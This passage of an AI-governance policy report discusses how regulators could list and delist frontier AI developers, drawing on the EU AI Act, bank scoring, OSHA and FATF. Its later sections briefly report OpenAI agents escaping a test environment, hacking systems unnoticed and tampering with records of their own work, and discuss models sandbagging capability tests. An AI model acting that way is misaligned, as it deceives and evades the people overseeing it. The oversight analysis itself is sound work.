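These results depend heavily on the assumption that the indicators are independent, which is doubtful for those that measure scale. Training compute and research spending tend to rise together because much of the spending goes on compute. If the two always gave the same result, a rule that counted both would count the same fact twice. If revenue always gave that result too, three of the five indicators would provide the same information.

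| Indicators required | All five independent | Compute and spending always agree | Compute, spending and revenue always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 99.8% and 41% | 99% and 34% | 97% and 27% |
| 2 or more | 97% and 8% | 94% and 13% | 85% and 11% |
| 3 or more | 84% and 1% | 78% and 3% | 70% and 10% |

The first figure in each cell shows what share of the developers that need scrutiny are listed, and the second shows the same for developers that do not need it. In the worst case, shown in the bottom right cell, every large developer meets three criteria on size alone, and no other developer can meet more than two. The rule therefore lists all the large developers and no others, so its five indicators perform no better than one. Treasury's two trade criteria had a similar effect on its July 2026 list.

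Real indicators overlap less than this, but the overlap is substantial. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends compute as a test partly because it correlates with what models can do. Because of that correlation, a regulator that already measures compute learns less from adding a measure of capability than from adding an unrelated measure. Capability tests also overlap with each other. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission, cites earlier research in which three underlying factors accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark results, so a regulator would learn very little from adding ten more benchmarks of the same kind.

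Two good indicators will often occur together across the industry because both are more common among developers that need scrutiny, and this overlap is harmless. Overlap is a problem when the indicators also occur together among developers that do not need scrutiny, for example because both reflect the developer's size.

One remedy is to group indicators that measure much the same thing and require at least one indicator from each group. If the three measures of size always agree and the other two indicators are independent signs of conduct, a rule that requires size and at least one sign of conduct lists 64 per cent of developers that need scrutiny and 2 per cent of the rest. Compared with requiring any three of the five indicators, this rule makes a fifth as many mistaken listings but misses 36 per cent of the developers that need scrutiny instead of 30. It misses every small developer,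 however badly that developer behaves, so the size group should contain at least one measure that a small but capable developer can meet.

### The EU's presumption, rebuttal and designation

The EU's AI Act uses a simple test for most cases and judgement for the rest. It classifies models, not developers, and places extra duties on the provider of any model "with systemic risk". According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

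The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU's rules cover more models than any American state law, according to CSIS. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. A provider may learn this before training starts. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate total training compute before the main training run. A study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, likewise suggests that developers notify the Commission when they commit the resources.

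A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies. The guidelines make this difficult in several ways:

- The provider has to prove its case, with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.
- The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time, so the standard rises as the technology improves. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold.
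- Safeguards do not count. A provider cannot argue that a highly capable model belongs outside the class because it has made the model safe.
- The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the provider must notify again should the facts change substantially.

In return, a provider whose arguments fail gets a draft of the decision, a chance to respond, access to its file and written reasons.

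Excluding safeguards separates whether a model is powerful enough to deserve attention from whether its developer is handling it well. The extra scrutiny is meant to assess the second question, though the exclusion may still seem unfair to careful developers. A watchlist could likewise ignore safeguards when applying its indicators of scale, and let developers contest the conduct indicators on their merits.

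The Commission can designate models that the compute test misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the act, which include the size and quality of the training data, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered users. The act sets no formula and doesn't require a model to meet a certain number of criteria. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives part of the act's explanatory preamble, calls for an "overall assessment". Under the market-impact criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

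The number of users is hard to combine with the other criteria because it indicates a different kind of danger. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give the example of a popular chatbot with a political bias. Each conversation shifts a user's views slightly, and across millions of users the effect on society could be large even if the model is far from the frontier. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already but are less severe than the catastrophes a highly capable model might cause. A score that adds the number of users to capability would hide this difference, but an official making an overall assessment can consider the two dangers separately and say which one justifies the designation.

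The EU's approach is adaptable, but companies cannot calculate the result of an overall assessment in advance. Precedents would help companies predict it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but the Commission does not appear to have done so yet.

### How regulators score the largest banks

Since 2011, international regulators have kept a list of global systemically important banks, meaning banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for national regulators, designed the scoring method. It gives equal weight to five categories: a bank's size, its links to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity, and its cross-border business. For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's figure by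 the total for a large sample of the world's banks and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 2 per cent of the total gets 200 points.

Suppose a bank scores 200 for size, 150 for links, 50 for replaceability, 100 for complexity and 100 for cross-border business. Its average is 120, and the threshold is 130. If its share of cross-border business grows from 1 to 1.6 per cent, the average rises to 132 and the bank joins the list. Banks on the list must hold more capital, and those with higher scores must hold more still. Supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank that scores below the threshold. *Almost G-Sibs*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that three Chinese lenders, Bank of Communications, China Merchants and Industrial Bank, had scores close to the threshold.

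Scoring by share could remain useful to AI regulators long after a threshold in FLOP or dollars had gone out of date, because shares stay meaningful when everyone's budget is growing severalfold a year. Epoch AI attributes an estimated 6.1 million chips to five leading companies at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI used 28 per cent and SpaceXAI 10 per cent. But shares don't measure the level of danger, so if every developer's models became twice as dangerous in a year, all the scores would stay the same.

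The weights are a harder problem. Hobbhahn and his co-authors let the data choose them. Using results for more than 30 models, they applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of tests that best accounts for the differences between models. The resulting weights for four benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 2.60 |
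| GPQA-diamond | Advanced science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Difficult mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

To score a model, a regulator writes each test result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. The cut-off is 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was the study's example of a borderline model. A model with results of 70, 45, 50 and 88 per cent scores 0.93 and falls below the cut-off. Three more percentage points on the science test would raise its score to 1.03.

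GPT-4o was released in 2024, so that cut-off would now cover many models well behind the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

In a simpler version of the method, the four weights came out almost exactly equal. When indicators overlap this much, the choice of weights hardly matters and a plain average will do. Weights matter far more when indicators have little in common, but statistical analysis cannot determine them in that case. For example, a regulator has to decide how many refusals of outside testing equal a tenfold increase in compute, and defend that decision, because no analysis of past data will establish the answer.

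### Mehta's score for AI models

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the banking rules to AI and proposes a class of "systemically important AI institutions". These would be laboratories whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the AI industry, because of what their models can do, how much compute they control or how many other systems depend on them. The paper gives no formula for choosing these laboratories. Its formulas score individual models that a laboratory uses internally, and determine how much testing, auditing and isolation each one needs.

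The main score is Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR. It estimates how much harm a model could do if it turned out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's training compute. A is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system seen in the industry so far. R is its reach on the same scale, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

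Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has broad access to tools but cannot deploy code by itself, so A is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products, so R is 0.15. The score is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or about 3.2 × 10^25.

The laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which double the score to 6.4 × 10^25 and move the agent into the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25 in the example. Withholding information therefore disadvantages the laboratory, much as withholding data from Treasury disadvantages an economy.

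In a weighted sum, a high value on one indicator can make up for a low value on another. ECAR multiplies its factors instead, so one very low value pulls down the whole score, and it behaves rather like a rule that requires all criteria to be met. For example, a highly capable model in a sealed test environment, with the same compute, an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of only 0.001, would score about 2 × 10^23 and look almost harmless.

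Mehta therefore sets a minimum value, or floor, for R in any model above a certain capability level, and would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes. Mehta does not specify the floor, but if it were 0.05, the sealed model would score about 10^25, fifty times its score without a floor. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows why a floor is necessary.

A further measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving less weight to testers who are less independent or have less access. In Mehta's example, 1,680 hours of testing shrink to 588 weighted hours, against a required 1,000, mainly because the laboratory's own staff did most of the work. Another measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, tracks how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The agent in the example scores 0.62 against a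 required 0.75. Each shortfall adds to the model's requirements separately, so a laboratory cannot make up for too little testing with a model of limited reach.

To turn model scores into a rule for listing developers, a regulator would have to decide how to combine the scores of each developer's models. Adding them would penalise a developer for keeping several nearly identical versions of a model. Using only the highest score would overlook pairs of models that are more dangerous together than apart.

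### Gaming and the appearance of rigour

A published score gives developers a target. Mehta considers this the proposal's most important structural weakness, because laboratories could improve their scores without reducing the danger. Banks have done this with rules that require them to hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of their assets. Regulators let some banks estimate that riskiness with their own models, so banks chose assumptions that made their assets look safer.

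One remedy is a trailing measure, which averages over a recent period so that a developer gains little by looking good on a single day. Mehta would use a period of a few weeks to a few quarters, since AI changes much faster than banking. An average responds slowly to a sudden jump, so Mehta adds an exception that tightens controls at once when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

Another is a set of standard tables, with written rules for setting A and R that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way. The tables would also limit how far a laboratory's own estimate could fall below the standard figure. In banking, the figure from a bank's own model can no longer go below 72.5 per cent of the standard one. If an AI regulator copied that percentage, a laboratory that put its ECAR at 2 × 10^25 when the standard table gave 5 × 10^25 would have to use at least 3.6 × 10^25.

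Under dual disclosure, the laboratory would report both its own figure and the standard one. Everyone could then see a gap like the one between 2 and 5, and auditors would have an obvious place to start. Mehta would also give outside auditors the right to check the values, with penalties for serious misreporting. Developers could still try to influence the inputs, for example by splitting one agent with wide access into several that each appear to have little.

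Developers can game capability tests in a different way, by making a model do badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in steps to save money, so that a model scoring below 65 per cent on the first benchmark needs no further tests. A developer could then escape the remaining tests by making its model underperform on one cheap test. They expect the damage to a company's reputation to discourage this, which is plausible for a product on sale but much less so for a model kept inside the company. Their stronger safeguard is to use the regulator's result if it is better than the developer's with the same method.

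A more basic objection, which Mehta addresses, is that such scores only look rigorous. Auditors can check banks' balance sheets and markets constantly reprice them, but nothing comparable exists for the autonomy or reach of an AI model. ECAR is therefore an estimate built on other estimates, and its ratios and tiers might lead officials to trust it more than they should. Mehta replies that the proposal borrows the purpose of the banking rules, not their exact form, and that the scores are measuring tools for a pilot project to calibrate and possibly refute.

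This reply is reasonable, but the objection stands until somebody runs the pilot. All the thresholds in the example are illustrative. With the lowest plausible values for autonomy and reach, the invented agent would score 1.7 × 10^25 instead of 6.4 × 10^25, a nearly fourfold range that crosses the tier boundary. A regulator could use a number that rough to decide which laboratory to question first, but not to justify ranking two similar laboratories, let alone penalizing one.

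### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical developers illustrate how the rules differ. Alder is a large, careful company. Birch is a small company that releases capable open-weight models and has a poor safety record. Cedar is a well-funded laboratory with no product.

| Indicator | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | No, but has booked the chips to do so |
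| Spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Best model is less than a year behind the frontier | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Refuses outside testing | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same safeguard has failed twice | No | Yes | No known failure |

One possible rule lists any developer that meets at least three of the five criteria. Another gives 35 points for compute, 20 for spending, 20 for capability, 10 for refusing tests and 15 for a repeated failure, and lists any developer with 50 or more. Under a third, which follows the EU's approach, a developer is presumed to belong on the list once it has passed 10^26 FLOP or knows that it will, and officials can add others if they give reasons.

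| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Listed (3) | Listed (3) | Not listed (2) |
| Weighted score | Listed (75) | Not listed (45) | Not listed (30) |
| Presumption with discretion | Listed | Listed only if officials add it | Listed before training begins |

Only Alder gets the same result under every rule, and it is arguably the developer that least needs to be on the list. The weighted score leaves Birch off because most of the points are for size. Moving five points from compute to repeated failures would bring Birch to exactly 50 and put it on the list, so whether it is listed depends on a choice of weights that no evidence can settle. Only the presumption covers Cedar early, because it counts a training run that has not happened yet.

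How the regulator treats the missing value matters as much as which rule it chooses. If it assumes that Cedar's unreleased model is close to the frontier, Cedar meets three criteria, scores 50 points, and joins the list under all three rules.

A regulator could also list only developers that meet at least one criterion of scale, counting capability as scale, and at least one of conduct. This would put Birch and Cedar on the list but not Alder. Leaving Alder off matters relatively little, since the state laws already require a company of its size to publish a risk framework and report incidents. But Alder's record might be clean because it conceals problems well, and no method of counting the indicators would reveal that. Officials would therefore still need the power to add a developer on other evidence, such as a whistleblower's report.

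## How long a developer should stay on the list

A watchlist needs an exit rule, a set of conditions for removal separate from the conditions for listing. If a regulator removed developers as soon as they stopped meeting the listing rule, it would remove many that still needed monitoring. Indicators fluctuate for reasons unrelated to danger, as Switzerland's trade surplus did when investors bought gold. An improvement may also be temporary, since a company can invite outside testers in the month of a review and turn them away afterwards. And a developer close to a threshold might go on and off the list at every review, which would waste the regulator's time and lead everyone else to ignore the list.

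The invented industry of 40 developers shows roughly how often a developer would leave the list by luck alone. In that industry, a rule requiring three of five indicators lists 84 per cent of the developers that need scrutiny. If the regulator reviews every developer every six months and the result of each review is independent of the others, a listed developer that still needs scrutiny has a 16 per cent chance of a clean review, meaning one at which it does not meet the listing rule.

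| Clean reviews in a row needed for exit | Chance that a developer needing scrutiny leaves within three years | Shortest stay for a developer listed by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 6 months |
| 2 | 11% | 12 months |
| 3 | 1.4% | 18 months |

If reviews were independent, requiring a second clean review would prevent most wrongful exits. It would prevent fewer in practice, because a developer that hid a problem from one review will probably manage to hide it from the next. The second review also adds six months to the stay of a developer that should never have been on the list.

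### Five kinds of exit rule

| Exit rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum stay | A set time on the list, whatever the indicators show | Three years for American employers with severe safety violations |
| Run of clean reviews | Several good results in a row | A year below the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act |
| Lower exit threshold | A value well below the one that led to listing | None of the regimes described here |
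| Wait before reassessment | A set time before the company may ask for removal | Six months under the EU's AI Act |
| Proof of repair | Evidence that the company has fixed the problem | Inspection visits to countries on the anti-money-laundering grey list |

Most regimes combine two or more of these. Treasury's two-report minimum, for example, is both a minimum stay and a run of clean reviews. None of these rules was written for a watchlist of AI developers, so they need some adaptation.

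### A year below the threshold

The Digital Services Act has the simplest exit rule, and it now applies to an AI product. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and also designated the platforms Reddit and Roblox. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the three services have until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to minors and elections. Search Engine Journal points out that designation is not a finding of wrongdoing. Designation is like a watchlist in that respect, although it carries heavier duties.

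A service leaves this class if it stays below 45 million average monthly users in the EU for an "uninterrupted period of one year", according to the act's text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Services must update their user figures at least every six months, according to the European Commission, so a single figure back above 45 million should restart the one-year period.

Roblox shows why the law needs the full-year waiting period. It estimated its audience at 46.6 million, so losing 4 per cent of its users would take it below the threshold. If it lost them over the winter and regained them by summer, an exit rule without a waiting period would lift its duties and reimpose them a few months later. Because it would have four months to comply after each designation, Roblox might spend much of its time preparing to resume duties that had just lapsed.

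ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users. It would have to lose 72 per cent of them, and not win them back for a year, before its DSA designation could end. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that these users are "only a slice" of ChatGPT's total. How easily a company can game an exit rule depends on how easily it can manipulate the indicator the rule uses. A company in OpenAI's position, for example, could lower its count of search users by making its chatbot search the web less often, without losing any of the chatbot's users.

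Services have rarely left. By November 2025 the Commission had made 25 designations and ended one, according to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). Popular services seldom lose most of their users, so this does not show that the exit rule is too strict. The threshold also stays meaningful for a long time. It equals a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it only if the population changes by at least 5 per cent from its 2020 level. So far the population has grown by 2.7 million, or well under one per cent. By contrast, hardly any developer would ever leave a watchlist with thresholds fixed in dollars or FLOP.

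The Digital Services Act uses the same threshold for entry and exit, and relies on the waiting period to prevent repeated listing and delisting. A regulator could instead set a lower threshold for exit. For example, it could list developers that spend $100 million a year on research compute and remove them only when they spend less than $80 million. A developer that spends $104 million, $97 million, $103 million and $96 million in successive years would then stay listed throughout, whereas with a single threshold its status would change every year.

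A developer whose spending settles at $90 million would leave the list after a year under the European method but would never leave under the lower threshold. The European result seems fairer if the regulator can measure spending accurately. But if estimates are as rough as those of Google DeepMind's chips, a developer could appear to cross a threshold without having changed, and a wide gap between the entry and exit thresholds protects better against that.

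### When a developer may ask to leave

Under the AI Act, it is up to the provider to request a reassessment if the European Commission has used its discretion to designate a model as having systemic risk. The provider can do so six months after the decision at the earliest, according to the Commission. The request has to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

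The provision protects the regulator from a stream of appeals, but it doesn't set a minimum stay in the usual sense. Designations don't expire after six months or any other fixed period, so a provider that never requests a review may stay designated indefinitely. For a watchlist, this would favour companies with large legal departments, because a small developer might remain on the list only because it had nobody to write the request.

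The provision also covers only models that the Commission designated at its own discretion. It does not cover a model that entered the class by passing 10^25 FLOP, and that model's training compute will never fall.

California's SB 53 has the same feature. Under the current definition, a company that "has trained" a model above the compute threshold remains a frontier developer even if it deletes the model and stops developing AI. Only the revenue part of the test can lapse. A large frontier developer drops to the lower tier if its revenue in the previous calendar year was $500 million or less, and returns if its revenue rises above that again.

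Whether a developer leaves California's strict tier depends on its sales. A developer in financial trouble could leave the tier just as it was cutting its safety staff, while still offering the same models. A profitable company that had stopped training large models would stay in the tier. California also has no rule to prevent repeated switching, so a company whose annual sales alternated between $510 million and $490 million would change tiers every January.

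The people who maintain a watchlist can avoid the first problem by counting only recent events, such as a large training run in the past two years, rather than any large model the developer has ever trained. They then have to choose how far back to count.

### Exit on proof of repair

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, has kept a list of severe violators since June 2010. For the first two years it had no procedure for removing employers. By the time *Removal Criteria for the Severe Violator Enforcement Program* (Galassi, 2012) introduced one, OSHA had put 288 inspections into the programme. Under the new procedure, an employer could leave three years after its case became final.

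OSHA's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)* (2022) moved the start of the three years to the date when OSHA receives acceptable proof that the employer has removed the hazards. Suppose an employer's case became final in January 2023, but the employer did not finish removing the hazards until January 2025. Under the old rule it could have left in January 2026, a year after removing them, but under the new rule it has to wait until January 2028. An employer still contesting its case can also start the three years early by removing the hazards during the dispute.

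To be removed from the list, the employer must wait and must also have paid its penalties, kept to any settlement and had at least one follow-up inspection. A new serious citation blocks removal only if it relates to the original hazards.

If a developer had to go three years without any incident to leave the list, it would have a strong reason to stop looking for incidents. A rule that counted only repeats of the failure that led to the listing, such as another escape from the same kind of test environment, would penalise honest reporting less.

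If OSHA cannot do the follow-up inspection within five years because a workplace has closed or its owner has gone out of business, it can move the case to a second list. The employer stays on that list until the agency makes contact and verifies the repairs. Officials keep searchable records of the company's legal name, trading names and ownership in case it reappears. An AI regulator would need something similar, since a listed developer could transfer its staff and chips to a new company with a clean record.

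OSHA, however, lists employers only after finding serious violations, most of them wilful or repeated, so the evidence behind its list is closer to that behind a blacklist. Three years is probably too long for a developer that nobody has accused of anything. OSHA's terms may also change, since the agency is updating the programme and has temporarily withdrawn the public logs, according to its *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)*.

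The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, relies more heavily on inspection. Its grey list names countries whose controls have serious gaps but whose governments have promised to fix them. Each country has a plan with deadlines. FATF's procedures date from 2022, and FATF (2022) records that it last amended them in June 2026. In the original version, once a country has completed its plan, a team of at least five people visits, normally for two days, and meets officials, a minister and private companies. The team checks that the reforms are in place and being sustained, and that the government is committed to continuing them. If FATF's members cannot agree on whether to remove a country, it stays on the list.

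There is no minimum stay, but removal takes time. FATF added Côte d'Ivoire to its grey list on 25 October 2024, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). It found the country's plan substantially complete on 19 June 2026 and removed it on 30 October, so the final check took more than four months. FATF also added Algeria in October 2024 and removed it in June 2026, after a visit.

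Verification cannot guarantee that the improvement will last. Iraq was on the grey list from 2013 to 2018, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026), and FATF (2026) put it back in June 2026. This doesn't prove that the inspectors of 2018 were wrong, because eight years passed and FATF has revised its assessment methods since Iraq left, but it suggests that a regulator should keep checking on a company after removal. Countries that leave the grey list continue to work with a regional body to sustain their reforms, and a developer could similarly answer a short questionnaire for a year or so.

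If a developer was on the list because its agents had escaped from a test environment, independent testers could visit and try to get out of the rebuilt one. They could also stage a break-in to see how quickly the staff noticed. Passing both tests would show that the repair worked on that day. The regulator would need a second test some months later, preferably unannounced, to know whether the company was maintaining the repair.

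### A developer that trains every 18 months

How many clean reviews a regulator should require before removing a developer from the list depends on how often the developer does what got it listed. Suppose a developer starts a very large training run every 18 months, and each run takes four months. The regulator reviews the developer every six months and lists it if it has started such a run since the last review.

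| Review | Large run begun since the last review? | Exit after two clean reviews | Exit after three clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Yes, in month 1 | Listed | Listed |
| Month 12 | No | Stays listed | Stays listed |
| Month 18 | No | Removed | Stays listed |
| Month 24 | Yes, in month 19 | Listed again | Stays listed |
| Month 30 | No | Stays listed | Stays listed |
| Month 36 | No | Removed | Stays listed |

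If the regulator requires two clean reviews, it removes the laboratory from the list in month 18. The next training run begins in month 19 and ends in month 23, a month before the laboratory returns to the list. The same thing happens with the run that begins in month 37. The regulator misses every training run, even though it watches the laboratory for two years out of three.

Requiring three clean reviews keeps the laboratory on the list, because each new run begins before the third clean review can take place. More generally, if T is the time between runs and r the time between reviews, the number of clean reviews required has to be at least

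k = T / r, rounded up to a whole number

If training runs happen every 18 months and reviews every six, k is 3. At 20 months between runs, T / r is 3.33, so k rounds up to 4. A laboratory that has stopped large training runs for good stays on the list six months longer with three reviews than with two.

The rule has little margin. If the laboratory postponed its second run from month 19 to month 25, it would have three clean reviews by month 24 and could start training the following week. It might postpone the run because chips arrived late, or deliberately because it knew the rule. Waiting six months would give rivals time to get ahead, so deliberate delay seems unlikely if being on the list is only a small burden.

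Counting planned runs as well as past ones would work better than adding a fourth review. If the regulator asked at each review about runs planned for the next year, the coming run would count against the laboratory at month 18, and the laboratory would stay on the list. This would work only if the laboratory answered truthfully or the regulator could see its cloud contracts.

Few developers are as regular as the one in this example, and a developer that trains almost continuously will never have a clean review on this indicator anyway. The example matters most for smaller developers that save up for an occasional large run, and for other periodic events, such as external tests that a company commissions only before a major release.

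### The objection that long listings punish reform

A developer that has dismissed careless managers and rebuilt its safeguards may resent spending another year on a list with companies that have changed nothing. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart, and they may still be wary of the developer after it leaves the list. Grey-listed countries can face extra checks and delays from foreign banks, and removal does not guarantee cheaper borrowing, according to allAfrica. When FATF removed four countries in October 2026, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (National Law Review, 2026) advised American banks to reassess the risk rather than automatically relax their controls.

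The second part of the objection concerns incentives. Under a fixed term, a developer that repairs its safeguards in month 2 leaves on the same day as one that waits until month 35. Suppose being on the list costs a developer $200,000 a month in staff time. If the regulator removes developers one year after a verified repair, the first leaves in month 14 and the second in month 47, so the delay costs the second developer $6.6 million. OSHA likewise said it let employers start the waiting period for removal early to encourage them to fix hazards while their cases were still open.

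So the objection is strong against fixed terms but much weaker against periods that start when the developer fixes the problem. It is also weaker when being listed has lighter consequences, but so is the incentive to get off the list. A company that loses only a few hours a month to meetings gains little by leaving. A regulator with a light-touch watchlist should therefore not expect the prospect of removal to change developers' behavior much, and should base the length of a listing on how long it needs to watch the developer.

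The most direct response is to let a developer leave the list early if it has verified evidence to support its case. OSHA lets an employer leave after two years instead of three if it signs a stricter settlement and sets up a system for finding and removing hazards. An independent specialist must verify that the system is working, and OSHA must approve the specialist because a company that could choose and pay its own verifier would look for a lenient one. OSHA also carries out its own follow-up inspection.

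FATF also lets a country avoid the list altogether if it fixes its main weaknesses during an initial observation period, before FATF names it publicly. An AI regulator could write to a developer privately and give it, say, three months to explain or correct an indicator of conduct. It would be unwise to offer this to a developer whose next training run is about to start.

Early exit cannot work for every indicator, since a developer has no way to repair being large. The exit condition has to fit the reason for the listing:

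| Reason for listing | Suitable condition for exit |
|---|---|
| Very large training runs or research budget | A period below a lower threshold that lasts longer than one training cycle |
| Refusal of outside testing | A completed test, and access to the next model before its release |
| The same safeguard has failed twice | An independent check of the repair, then a period without a repeat |
| Missing data | Delivery of the data, including for the period that was missing |

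A developer listed for two reasons would have to meet the conditions for both. Tying removal to the reasons for listing is fairer than setting the same period for everyone, and it lets each company know what it can do to leave. It is also more work for the regulator, which has to record its reasons for each listing and check several kinds of evidence.

### The objection that AI moves too fast

Review cycles look slow compared with AI development. Z.ai released a successor to GLM-5.2 within five months, so a regulator that reviewed developers every six months could have missed one of the two models. Even a process the Commission describes as fast took most of a year with the retailer Shein. The company opened its European marketplace to outside sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later.

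This is a serious objection to slow listing and a weaker one to slow removal. A regulator that lists a developer six months late may miss an entire training run, while a developer removed six months late has to answer some unnecessary questions. A regulator could therefore list a developer at any time after an event, such as a serious incident or a large chip order, but consider removals only at its regular reviews.

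Fast progress is a reason to avoid very long listing periods for indicators of scale. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs become 125 times larger in three years. A developer listed for one very large run, and kept on the list for OSHA's three years without doing another, would by then be under scrutiny for a run less than a hundredth the size of those at the frontier. A minimum of 18 months to two years would cover most training cycles without keeping developers listed for runs that far below the frontier.

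If the listing rule compares developers with the frontier, a company can leave the list without becoming any safer, because its rivals have improved. Its models can still do everything they could when the regulator listed it. If it has published the models' weights, people will go on using them after it leaves. The regulator could keep such a developer on the list until tests showed that the public copies no longer gave attackers any significant advantage over what was already available.

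The regulator can also be at fault for slow reviews, as Treasury was for its late reports. The exit rule should therefore specify what happens when a review doesn't take place. Keeping developers on the list would penalize them for the regulator's delay, but letting the listing lapse would mean the regulator loses oversight of them when it is busiest, perhaps because of an incident at another company. One compromise is to let a listing lapse if the regulator is more than three months late, unless the developer caused the delay by withholding information.

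## What regulators can see and what data are missing

Listing and exit rules work only if regulators can tell whether a developer meets the criteria. Regulators get some of the facts from legally required reports, and outsiders can estimate others from chip sales, satellite images or job advertisements. But much of what regulators most want to know happens inside the company and leaves little trace outside it.

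### Reports that the law requires

| Report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California: summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York: disclosure statement | 1 January 2027, then every two years or after a material change | DIGIT, which publishes the developers' names |
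| New York: critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | DIGIT |
| New York: summary of risks from internal use | 30 days after each quarter, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule | DIGIT |
| EU: notification of a model above 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks after the model passes the threshold, or the provider learns that it will | European Commission |

New York's incident reports and summaries don't exist yet, because its law takes effect in January 2027. California already has a confidential online portal, which members of the public can also use to report incidents, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. From 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised totals, which will give outsiders their first official figures. New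 York's annual report starts a year later.

The incident reports will not cover every serious incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two, tampering with or theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A foreign government could therefore steal a frontier model without the developer having to report it, as long as nobody was hurt. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition.

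Even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may not qualify as a reportable incident under California's SB 53. By all accounts it injured nobody and did far less than a billion dollars of damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own work, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking part in an evaluation, and the state could respond that the evaluation tested hacking, not deception. The state would still have to show that the behaviour raised the risk of catastrophe. In the Carnegie report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues write that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

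California's deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. If agents hack other systems unnoticed for two months, as OpenAI's reportedly did, the state may not hear of it until eleven weeks after it began. Both states can fine only large frontier developers for failing to report. A laboratory with little revenue must also report, but neither act imposes a civil penalty if it doesn't.

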